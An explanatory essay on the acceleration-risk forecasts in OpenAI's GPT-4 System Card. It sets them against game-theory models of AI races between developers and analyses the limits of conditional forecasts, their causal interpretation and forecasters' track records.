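# The forecasts on racing that OpenAI commissioned before launching GPT-4

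## GPT-4, its system card and the question of delay

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it on 14 March 2023 along with the *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and what the company had done about them. About three hundred words of the card discuss the risk that the launch itself would speed up a race between AI developers. To gauge this risk, OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch would affect the race.

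The forecasters predicted that several measures would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicising it more quietly. OpenAI launched the model without announcing any further delay.

### The model and the company

GPT-4 took in text and images and answered in text. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of documents. The company then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people ranked sample answers and the model was trained towards the kind they preferred. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it outperformed existing models on most tests. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it got 86.4% right, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and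 75.2% for the best model from outside OpenAI. GPT-4 still made up facts, and OpenAI warned users about that, but its lead was clear. The lead matters to the question of racing because a launch can prompt rivals to race only if they see an advance worth matching.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". Competition was already affecting OpenAI's own conduct, regardless of how the launch later affected other companies.

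According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, with anything above the limit belonging to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled both entities. When OpenAI announced the arrangement, it wrote that the subsidiary's first duty was to the Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, and that investors and employees signed agreements accepting this even at the cost of their financial stake.

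Microsoft, the main investor, pledged $1 billion around the time of the 2019 change, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Its backing had grown to billions by November 2023, but it still could not give the board orders. Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that the directors could remove the chief executive without anyone's consent, including Microsoft's. The capped-profit form lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation.

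On paper, the board had the power to hold GPT-4 back for another six months, and the investors had agreed that their returns came second. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch sooner, since Microsoft was building products on its technology. The GPT-4 System Card does not say whether the board saw the forecasts.

### From August 2022 to March 2023

In August 2022, about seven months before its release, GPT-4 finished training and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it for weaknesses. "Finished training" probably refers only to the first stage, because work on the model's behaviour continued until the launch.

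On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, although the company already had the stronger GPT-4. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a step in its "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing successive models early so that society and the company learn from their use. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted an account that described the launch as quiet, yet a million people used the chatbot within five days.

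Microsoft's new Bing followed on 7 February 2023, rebuilt around AI-generated answers and a chat window (Microsoft, 2023). Bass (2023) reported that Microsoft aimed to gain ground on Google by offering these features first. The chat window may have been the public's first contact with GPT-4. The AI Report's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Unveiled*, a secondary account, reports that Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that Bing had been running on the model for several weeks.

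OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name that day, 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got access immediately, and software developers joined a waiting list. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described the release as another move in an intensifying competition. OpenAI published the system card the same day, both separately and as part of the technical report.

A further six months, counted from the actual launch, would have moved GPT-4 to the middle of September 2023. OpenAI had already delayed the launch, and it names acceleration as one of its reasons. The current system card gives six months for the safety work before launch, while an earlier wording gave eight. Neither figure separates the time that testing would have taken anyway from time that OpenAI added out of concern about a race, so that concern may have delayed the launch by months or not at all.

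### What a system card is

A system card is a document published with a model that describes the model's risks, the tests done and the safeguards added. OpenAI took the idea from two earlier formats. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019, which are short fact sheets on what a model is for and how well it performs, and Meta introduced system cards in February 2022. The word "system" refers to the model together with what surrounds it, such as rules of use, limits on access and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI has kept the format and published a system card for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025).

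The developer writes the system card and decides what goes into it. For GPT-4, more than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI examine the model and its risks, and others commented on drafts. OpenAI says that taking part in the testing did not mean endorsing its deployment plans. For the forecasts, however, readers have only OpenAI's summary.

The main text runs to thirty pages, and the greater part of it goes through twelve areas of risk:

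- hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact
- harmful content
- social bias and unequal quality of service
- disinformation and influence operations
- the spread of weapons
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- risky emergent behaviours, such as seeking power or resources
- interactions with other systems
- economic impacts
- acceleration
- overreliance by users

The remaining chapters describe how OpenAI adjusted the model and policed its use.

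OpenAI followed its usual pattern on cybersecurity. It hired outside specialists, who found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was bad at writing attacks that exploited them. The company then trained the model to refuse malicious requests and expanded its monitoring. For disinformation, testers judged that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the version it launched to show what its safeguards achieved. It also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and found that the tendency to answer forbidden requests had fallen by 82%. Tests of this sort are based on the assumption that the danger lies in something the model might produce, and that a developer can train the model not to produce it.

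Acceleration, covered in section 2.12 of the card, does not fit that pattern, because it does not arise from a prompt that the model could refuse. A GPT-4 that never gave a dangerous answer would still have shown rivals what was possible and investors what customers wanted. Good behaviour might even have increased the risk, since a more dependable model is a more attractive product and puts more pressure on competitors.

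Of the other risks in the system card, economic impact is the most similar to racing, because a model can put people out of work even if it behaves perfectly. But it does so only when people use it, whereas a competitor can change its plans after watching a demonstration. OpenAI asked the forecasters about the parts of the release it could adjust, which were the date, the publicity and the terms on which it sold access.

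### What "acceleration risk" means

OpenAI uses the term "acceleration risk" for the risk that "racing dynamics" will lead to "a decline in safety standards, the diffusion of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines". In a racing dynamic, each developer moves faster or takes less care because others might get ahead.

Safety standards decline when, for example, a developer that had planned three months of testing settles for three weeks because a competitor has announced a launch date. A newspaper makes a similar compromise when it hears that a rival has the same story and prints before its second source has called back.

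Bad norms spread by imitation. If one AI company releases a model before outsiders have examined it, or publishes little about how it works, and keeps its customers, other companies may copy it until people take the practice for granted. OpenAI's silence about how it made GPT-4 could have worsened one part of acceleration risk while easing another, because it made secrecy easier for the next company to defend but also withheld information that would have helped rivals catch up.

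AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Accelerating them means reaching that level sooner, which happens when money, computer chips and skilled people move into the field earlier than they otherwise would have. This is harmful because it gives safety research and legislation fewer years to catch up.

These harms can occur separately. Investors might pour money into the field and speed up progress without any company testing less carefully. A frightened company might skip its tests to rush out a product that doesn't advance the state of the art. A rise in spending after March 2023 is therefore weak evidence about safety standards, as a botched launch is about timelines. OpenAI asked its forecasters about "concrete indicators", meaning observable events or quantities that stand in for acceleration, but the system card does not list them, so readers cannot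 tell which of the harms the predictions mainly concerned.

### The questions it leaves

What did the forecasters predict, and how much of it can readers recover from so short a summary? How closely did the March 2023 launch resemble the one they associated with less acceleration? Were they right that AI development would have gone more slowly, or more carefully, if GPT-4 had arrived in September?

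Nothing published shows that the forecasters gave OpenAI any advice, so the published record does not support a charge that OpenAI ignored their advice. The forecasters predicted effects, and someone could expect a delay to reduce acceleration but still favour launching if the product's benefits or the lessons from its use seemed worth more. OpenAI describes its decision as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, but does not say how much weight it gave to slowing the race.

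It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were right, because only one of the launches they considered took place and OpenAI reported the direction of the effect on acceleration without a probability or a size. It called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental". OpenAI did publish a forecast that others could check in the technical report, which describes how it predicted GPT-4's final "loss", a measure of error in predicting text, before training was complete. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is the computing power spent on training and a, b and c are constants, and printed the prediction beside the result.

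## Why AI races were thought dangerous before GPT-4 (2013–2022)

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI refers readers to one work for background on acceleration risk, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The eight-page report came from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how careful competing teams would be if the first to build a very powerful AI gained a large advantage. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.

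### The race as a game

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

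A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds a rival winning. When e is 0, the team does not care who builds the AI. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company that expects to lose its whole market to the winner has a high e even if it feels no hatred.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

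### How much safety a leader can afford

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

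s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The follower has a reason to overtake the leader if the leader is safer than Δ/e, while a leader less safe than Δ/e takes extra risk without gaining anything. The leader's safety in equilibrium is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing these steps. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derived it again as a special case of a broader model.

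With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it has no reason to, because losing gives it an expected value of 0.2 (half of 0.4). If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. A lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

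Neither team in this example is reckless by nature. The leader would prefer to be safer, but then it would lose the race to a rival that was even less careful.

### Enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can make up for lower capability by skimping on safety when µ is small.

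They compare three levels of information: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. The calculation is shortest in the first case. A team that lowers its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But with n equally placed teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so lowering safety adds ε/n to the risk of disaster in those cases. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams (n), more enmity (e) or a smaller role for skill (µ).

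Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Range of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With µ and enmity both at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and from 67% to 83% in the other two settings. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At enmity 0.5, five teams are more dangerous than two when µ is 2 (44% against 19%), but slightly less dangerous when µ is 4 (4.0% against 4.7%). In this setting only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely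 to win when there are more teams in the race.

The paper's best-known result is that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues overstate this in the abstract, where they claim that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Teams are safest when they know neither, but the second row of the table shows that two teams can be safer knowing both than knowing only their own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. Public knowledge increases the danger when two strong teams learn that they are nearly level, but reduces it when they learn that one is far ahead.

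Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to a situation in which teams don't know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That had become less true by 2023, as OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss showed. If the theory is right, developers had by then left the safest setting, regardless of what they told one another.

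### Later models

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, writing about states rather than companies, add luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, the first of two teams wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team ahead by 0.2 wins about 73% of the time when m is 5 and about 98% of the time when m is 20. If m is 0, both teams are equally likely to win, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

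Luck changes the result about information. It makes cutting corners less useful, and it makes public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In an example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public and private knowledge are equally risky when decisiveness (m) is about 6. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as researchers become more certain of how to proceed, as happened with the atomic bomb between 1939 and 1942.

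Among their historical cases, Sputnik is the closest parallel to a product launch. Before October 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. He reversed course after the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, and an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

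Secrecy failed in the case of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its force quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles, and it learned the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that its mechanisms can occur but not how often.

Other work relaxes the assumption that only the winner's safety counts. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides take less care when the loser can deploy the technology too, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This is closer to the chatbot market, where several companies release products and any of them could cause harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers who ignore safety move faster but bear any disaster alone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races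 in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others discover their carelessness and refuse to adopt their products. Both assumptions suit an ordinary product failure better than a catastrophe, which would also harm careful developers.

Researchers disagree about whether a large lead makes a race safer. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a bigger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper on races between states, likewise finds that a laggard's restraint depends on its capability and the hostility between the rivals. A laggard with no other way to catch up may gamble on a dangerous technology.

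Some experimental evidence now supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Playing a simplified game is very different from sitting on a company's board, but the result makes it less likely that the pressure to cut corners exists only in mathematical models.

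Secrecy also looks less attractive if developers are trying to agree to slow down, because a company can hardly trust a rival to hold back if it cannot see the rival's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a more basic idea, that racing is a developer's best choice no matter what its rival does. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, and that people overestimate the benefit of winning. If so, a developer may have selfish reasons to slow down, even without an agreement.

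### What the theory implies for a delayed launch

None of these models includes a launch date, so applying them to GPT-4 takes some interpretation. In the 2013 paper, a team wins by building the first transformative AI, and GPT-4 was a step towards that. Its launch could still have changed the size of OpenAI's lead, the number of competitors and what each of them knew.

Delaying GPT-4 might have made the race more dangerous by shrinking OpenAI's lead. Suppose that OpenAI was ahead by 0.4 and its closest rival had enmity of 0.5, so that OpenAI could maintain a safety level of at most 0.8. If the rival closed half the gap while OpenAI held back the finished GPT-4, that limit would fall to 0.4. But OpenAI could have kept working on its next model during the delay, so it would have lost ground mainly by forgoing revenue, investment and lessons from users.

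The launch itself, however, could shrink the lead by showing rivals what to aim for. It could also draw in new competitors, and going from two teams to five is among the most harmful changes in the model. Delaying the launch would have postponed both effects. A quieter launch might have reduced them while shrinking OpenAI's lead less than a delay would.

The information revealed by the launch could have raised or lowered the risk. If each developer knew only its own strength beforehand, the launch moved the race towards public knowledge of every developer's strength. In the table, that change lowers the risk from 56% to 42% in one row and raises it from 33% to 42% in another. Nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry in 2023, so there is no way to tell which row applies.

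The model also covers only part of what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk. It addresses declining safety standards but not timing, so it cannot show whether a launch brings powerful AI forward by a year. The model alone therefore could not support the forecasters' prediction that delaying the launch a further six months would reduce acceleration, which required evidence about real companies and investors.

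### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about the late stages of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

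OpenAI quotes the whole clause in a footnote to the system card's discussion of acceleration. A few weeks before the launch, it had also pointed to the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as part of its effort to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The clause fits the 2013 model. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and agreeing on common aims, which reduce the number of competitors and the enmity between them. OpenAI also says in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, and a team that really believes this has an enmity (e) close to 0 in the model.

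But in the formula Δ/e, the enmity (e) that limits the leader's safety is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. OpenAI's goodwill would therefore have made the race safer when OpenAI was behind. In March 2023 it was ahead, and the clause did not make its rivals less keen to catch up.

The clause did not require OpenAI to delay any release, including GPT-4. It applies only in the last stretch before AGI, and only if a rival that shares OpenAI's values is close to building it. The Charter names no outside judge to decide whether such a rival exists.

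Another part of the Charter, however, gives OpenAI a reason to keep pace with its rivals until the commitment to step aside could apply. OpenAI says there that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's newer principles left out the commitment, although the Charter still contained it in June 2026.

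### Cooperation between developers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined how companies might avoid such a race. They treated it as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care but each expects to gain by taking less. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for safety failures. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, where buyers could not easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm might fall on other people.

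Askell and colleagues set out the choice between two companies as a comparison of expected values. Let p be the probability that the other company develops its AI responsibly. Responsible development pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Here a is each company's payoff if both are responsible, and b is a company's payoff if it alone is responsible. A company gets c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. Suppose that a is 3, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 1. Each company then does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does. If lawsuits or lost customers reduce c to 2, a company does better by being responsible when p, the probability that the other company is responsible, is above one half.

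Companies can therefore make cooperation more likely by building trust, which raises p, and by changing the payoffs. Askell and colleagues propose correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests, doing joint research, opening development to more oversight and rewarding high safety standards. They also warn that cooperation is harder between close competitors, because each has more to gain by not cooperating.

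Askell and colleagues are less pessimistic than the 2013 model, partly because they doubt that the race must end. AI companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, which would give them repeated chances to reward each other's restraint or retaliate against carelessness. Askell and colleagues also accept that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that had been true of GPT-4, OpenAI would have lost less by waiting, and its rivals would have had less reason to hurry after it.

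Their definition of responsible development includes a willingness to delay a release until the developer has established that the system poses no risk to consumers or the public. OpenAI had recently released GPT-2, an earlier language model, in stages because of safety and security concerns. But in both cases, the concern is harm from the model itself. A company that delays a model it already considers safe, only to avoid provoking its rivals, gives up more and can demonstrate less benefit, because outsiders cannot easily tell that the delay kept a race from speeding up.

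Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their plans and conduct, within limits, so that others have grounds to trust them. This is compatible with the finding that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, if a company can show how careful it is without showing how far ahead it is. That is hard in a system card, because rivals can learn what the model can do from the same tests that demonstrate the developer's care.

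## How the forecasts were made and what they said (2022–2023)

OpenAI asked forecasters with a record of accurate prediction to help it learn how companies and investors might respond to GPT-4. In the system card, OpenAI says it asked them how "tweaking various features of the GPT-4 deployment", such as timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation, might affect acceleration risk.

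The launch date, publicity and terms of sale could each affect a race. The date determines when rivals first see what the model can do. Publicity affects how many rivals and investors notice it. The terms of sale affect how much business a competitor expects to lose, and so how urgently it needs its own product.

OpenAI put the words "concrete indicators of" in brackets before "acceleration risk". A forecaster can estimate the probability that a certain company will release a model by a certain date, but "racing" doesn't happen on a particular date, so the forecasters predicted observable indicators of it instead. The conclusion about acceleration risk therefore depends on how well OpenAI chose those indicators.

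The forecasters predicted that "several things" would reduce acceleration. OpenAI names two of them, a delay of "a further six months" and a quieter communications strategy than it had used for GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. It does not say whether all the forecasters agreed, whether this was the average of their answers, or whether the two measures would work better together. A launch in September with little publicity might have had both benefits, or the quieter strategy might have added little to the effect of the delay.

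It is also unclear when the six months begin. A reader on the day of publication would take "further" to mean after March 2023, but the forecasters must have answered earlier, perhaps when OpenAI was planning a different launch date. If they compared a launch in January with one in July, their prediction is less informative about a launch in September.

OpenAI then qualifies this forecast, saying it had learned from "recent deployments" that quiet communications can do little to limit acceleration when a product's capabilities are new and easy to use. It names no deployment, but the description fits ChatGPT, which spread quickly despite a quiet launch. If the forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was correcting them with evidence they had not seen. Otherwise, they expected quiet communications to help even after seeing them fail with ChatGPT.

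### What OpenAI did not publish

The system card leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the exercise:

- the forecasters' names and number
- the date of the exercise
- the wording of the questions, including the deadlines
- the indicators
- the probabilities, and how far the forecasters disagreed
- the size of any effect
- the other measures that they expected to reduce acceleration
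- any finding about commercialisation

The most serious omission is the size of the effects. If the forecasters thought a delay would cut the chance of some rival's launch from 60% to 58%, OpenAI could have described that result in the same words as a fall from 60% to 20%, but only the larger effect would be much of a reason to forgo six months of revenue.

OpenAI lists commercialisation among the three features it asked about but does not mention it again. It may be one of the unnamed "several things", or the forecasters may have expected it to make no difference or disagreed about it. Of the three features, it was the most directly tied to OpenAI's income.

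It is also unclear what the forecasters knew about GPT-4, which was secret for most of the period when the exercise could have taken place. Forecasters who had not used the model had to guess how impressive rivals would find it. Having used it would have given them an advantage they did not have in their earlier competitions.

OpenAI may have said little about the racing forecasts because its competitors would be interested in probabilities that named them. It was more open about its technical predictions. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It later reported that most of these forecasts were accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. OpenAI hoped that registering such predictions in advance would become a common goal in the field.

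A later survey by METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, shows how much more can be disclosed about forecasts of acceleration. METR questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. One question asked for the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. METR explained that each year would then bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to the release of GPT-5.

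METR's survey was small, and it was about AI speeding up its own development rather than companies hurrying because of their rivals. But readers know how many people answered it and roughly what would count as a yes, which they don't know about OpenAI's exercise.

### The staff behind the exercise

In the technical report, OpenAI credits Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker with "Acceleration forecasting". The list is alphabetical and gives no roles, so it does not show who wrote the questions, found the forecasters or analysed the answers. All four also helped test GPT-4 and contributed to the system card.

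These were OpenAI's own staff, but the company says it recruited the forecasters. It thanks dozens of outside testers by name in the technical report, but nobody for forecasting. Some of those testers could also have made forecasts, but the credits don't show it.

Two of the four, Sarah Shoker and Alan Hickey, worked on OpenAI's Geopolitics Team. According to their Lawfare profiles, Shoker led the team's research on how artificial general intelligence would affect international security, and Hickey studied "global competition dynamics" and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Shoker also has sole credit in the technical report for testing GPT-4 on weapons proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. She writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that she led the team for about three years and left OpenAI in June 2025.

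Kokotajlo was already known for his essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted the course of AI several years ahead. OpenAI hired him for its policy team, where he was limited in what he could speculate about publicly, according to *Introducing AI 2027*. He resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

OpenAI's summary remains the only account of the exercise. None of the four appears to have explained publicly how it worked, and no forecasting organisation appears to have said it took part.

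### How a conditional forecast works

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event, assuming something else happens. To compare two launch dates, OpenAI needed at least one such forecast of each indicator for each date.

The following example is invented, as are all its numbers. Suppose the indicator is the release of a comparable model by a rival company. A forecaster estimates the chance that this has happened by each of three dates:

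| If OpenAI launches GPT-4 in | By mid-March 2024 | By mid-September 2024 | By the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 60% | 80% | 98% |
| September 2023 | 45% | 70% | 97% |

The forecaster expects the delay to lower the chance of a rival release by 15 percentage points for a deadline of mid-March 2024, 10 points for mid-September, and almost nothing for the end of 2026. OpenAI's summary gives no deadline, but the same forecast can support saying either that a delay greatly slows the race or that it hardly matters, depending on which deadline is used.

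This pattern is likely for any indicator that tracks an event that will eventually happen anyway. Delaying a launch also delays when rivals can respond, so it nearly always lowers the chance that they respond by some early date. A company deciding on a launch would want to know whether rivals ever make up the lost time.

### Counting from the launch or from the calendar

OpenAI could also have asked whether a rival would catch up within twelve months of the launch. The invented forecaster gives a 60% chance for a launch in March 2023, with a deadline of mid-March 2024, and a 70% chance for a launch in September 2023, with a deadline of mid-September 2024. With this question, the delay appears to make a quick response more likely.

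While OpenAI delays GPT-4, the rival continues its own work, so it has less left to do when GPT-4 launches. Its model therefore arrives at a later date than it would have without the delay, but sooner after GPT-4's launch. The forecaster can predict both without having changed their mind.

Which count is right depends on the harm. Calendar dates suit the worry about AI timelines, which is about how soon powerful systems arrive, whoever builds them. The time between OpenAI's launch and a rival's is a closer measure of OpenAI's lead. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2013, the leading team has to take less care when its lead is smaller. A delay could therefore give society more time but leave OpenAI less room for precautions.

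OpenAI wrote only that a delay would "reduce acceleration". That wording better fits a count by calendar date, but acceleration risk also includes falling safety standards, for which the other count may matter more.

### What a delay would reveal

Even with a fixed date, the difference between two conditional forecasts may not be the effect of the delay, because a forecaster who learned that OpenAI had postponed GPT-4 would also infer something about why.

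In another invented case, a delay has no effect on rivals. The rivals are close behind OpenAI in 500 of 1,000 possible worlds and far behind in the other 500. A rival releases a comparable model by the deadline in 80% of the worlds where the rivals are close and in 20% of those where they are far behind. OpenAI has some idea of its rivals' progress and feels less pressure when they are far behind, so it delays in 200 of those worlds but in only 50 of the worlds where they are close.

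That makes 250 worlds with a delay. A rival meets the deadline in 40 of the 50 where it is close and in 40 of the 200 where it is far behind, for a total of 80 out of 250, or 32%. In the 750 worlds without a delay, it meets the deadline in 420, or 56%. A careful forecaster would give these two probabilities, which differ by 24 points even though delaying has no effect on whether the rival meets the deadline. The gap exists because OpenAI is more likely to delay when the rival is far behind.

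Problems with the model could mislead in the same direction. If late testing showed that GPT-4 was unreliable, OpenAI might postpone it, and rivals would have less reason to try to match it. A delay to add features could have the opposite effect by making the launch more impressive.

Statisticians write the conditional probability of a rival release given that a delay is observed as P(R | D), and the probability of a release if someone imposes a delay as P(R | do(D)). OpenAI needed the second because it was choosing the date. One way to elicit it is to ask forecasters to imagine that OpenAI picks the date by lottery, so that the date reveals nothing about the model or its rivals. Another is to tell them the reason for the delay and hold that reason fixed.

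The word "tweaking" suggests that OpenAI had this in mind, since it implies changing one part of the launch and leaving the rest alone. Whether the forecasters understood the question that way depends on their instructions, which OpenAI has not released. METR avoided most of this difficulty because it asked what to expect after AI reaches a certain level of ability. A forecaster answering that question should also consider what else reaching that level would reveal about the world.

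### How much weight the forecasters' record can bear

OpenAI uses "expert" in two senses in the system card. For the people who tested GPT-4, the word covers knowledge of a field and lived experience. For the forecasters, OpenAI determined expertise "empirically", from their record in forecasting competitions, so someone could qualify without having worked in AI.

The footnote that explains this cites *Superforecasting* (2015), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. It describes a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. Competitions of this sort commonly use the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is

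(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower is better. One lucky answer proves little, but an average over many questions separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Tetlock's team found that the best volunteers kept outperforming the rest in later years, which luck alone would not explain. But most of the questions had clear answers within about a year, and Tetlock's earlier research had found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast several years ahead.

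This record is a reason to trust the forecasters on questions such as whether a named company will release a model by December. It is a weaker reason to trust them on whether competition will erode safety standards, because the erosion might take years to show and observers might never agree on whether it had happened.

A forecaster's track record is also weak evidence of their skill at comparing launches. Once OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, nobody could score the forecasts for a September launch. If the invented forecaster's 60% and 45% had been real, only the 60% could have been tested. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record without any feedback on whether their estimates of effects are right. Publishing the questions would have let readers check the forecasts for the March launch, but not the estimated difference between the two launches.

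AI was also hard to forecast at the time. In 2022, the year GPT-4 finished training, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Language models improved faster in 2022 and 2023 than superforecasters and machine-learning researchers expected. People who underestimate how good the next models will be may also underestimate how fast competitors can respond to them.

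Later forecasts did better on some questions than on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Their median forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
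| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
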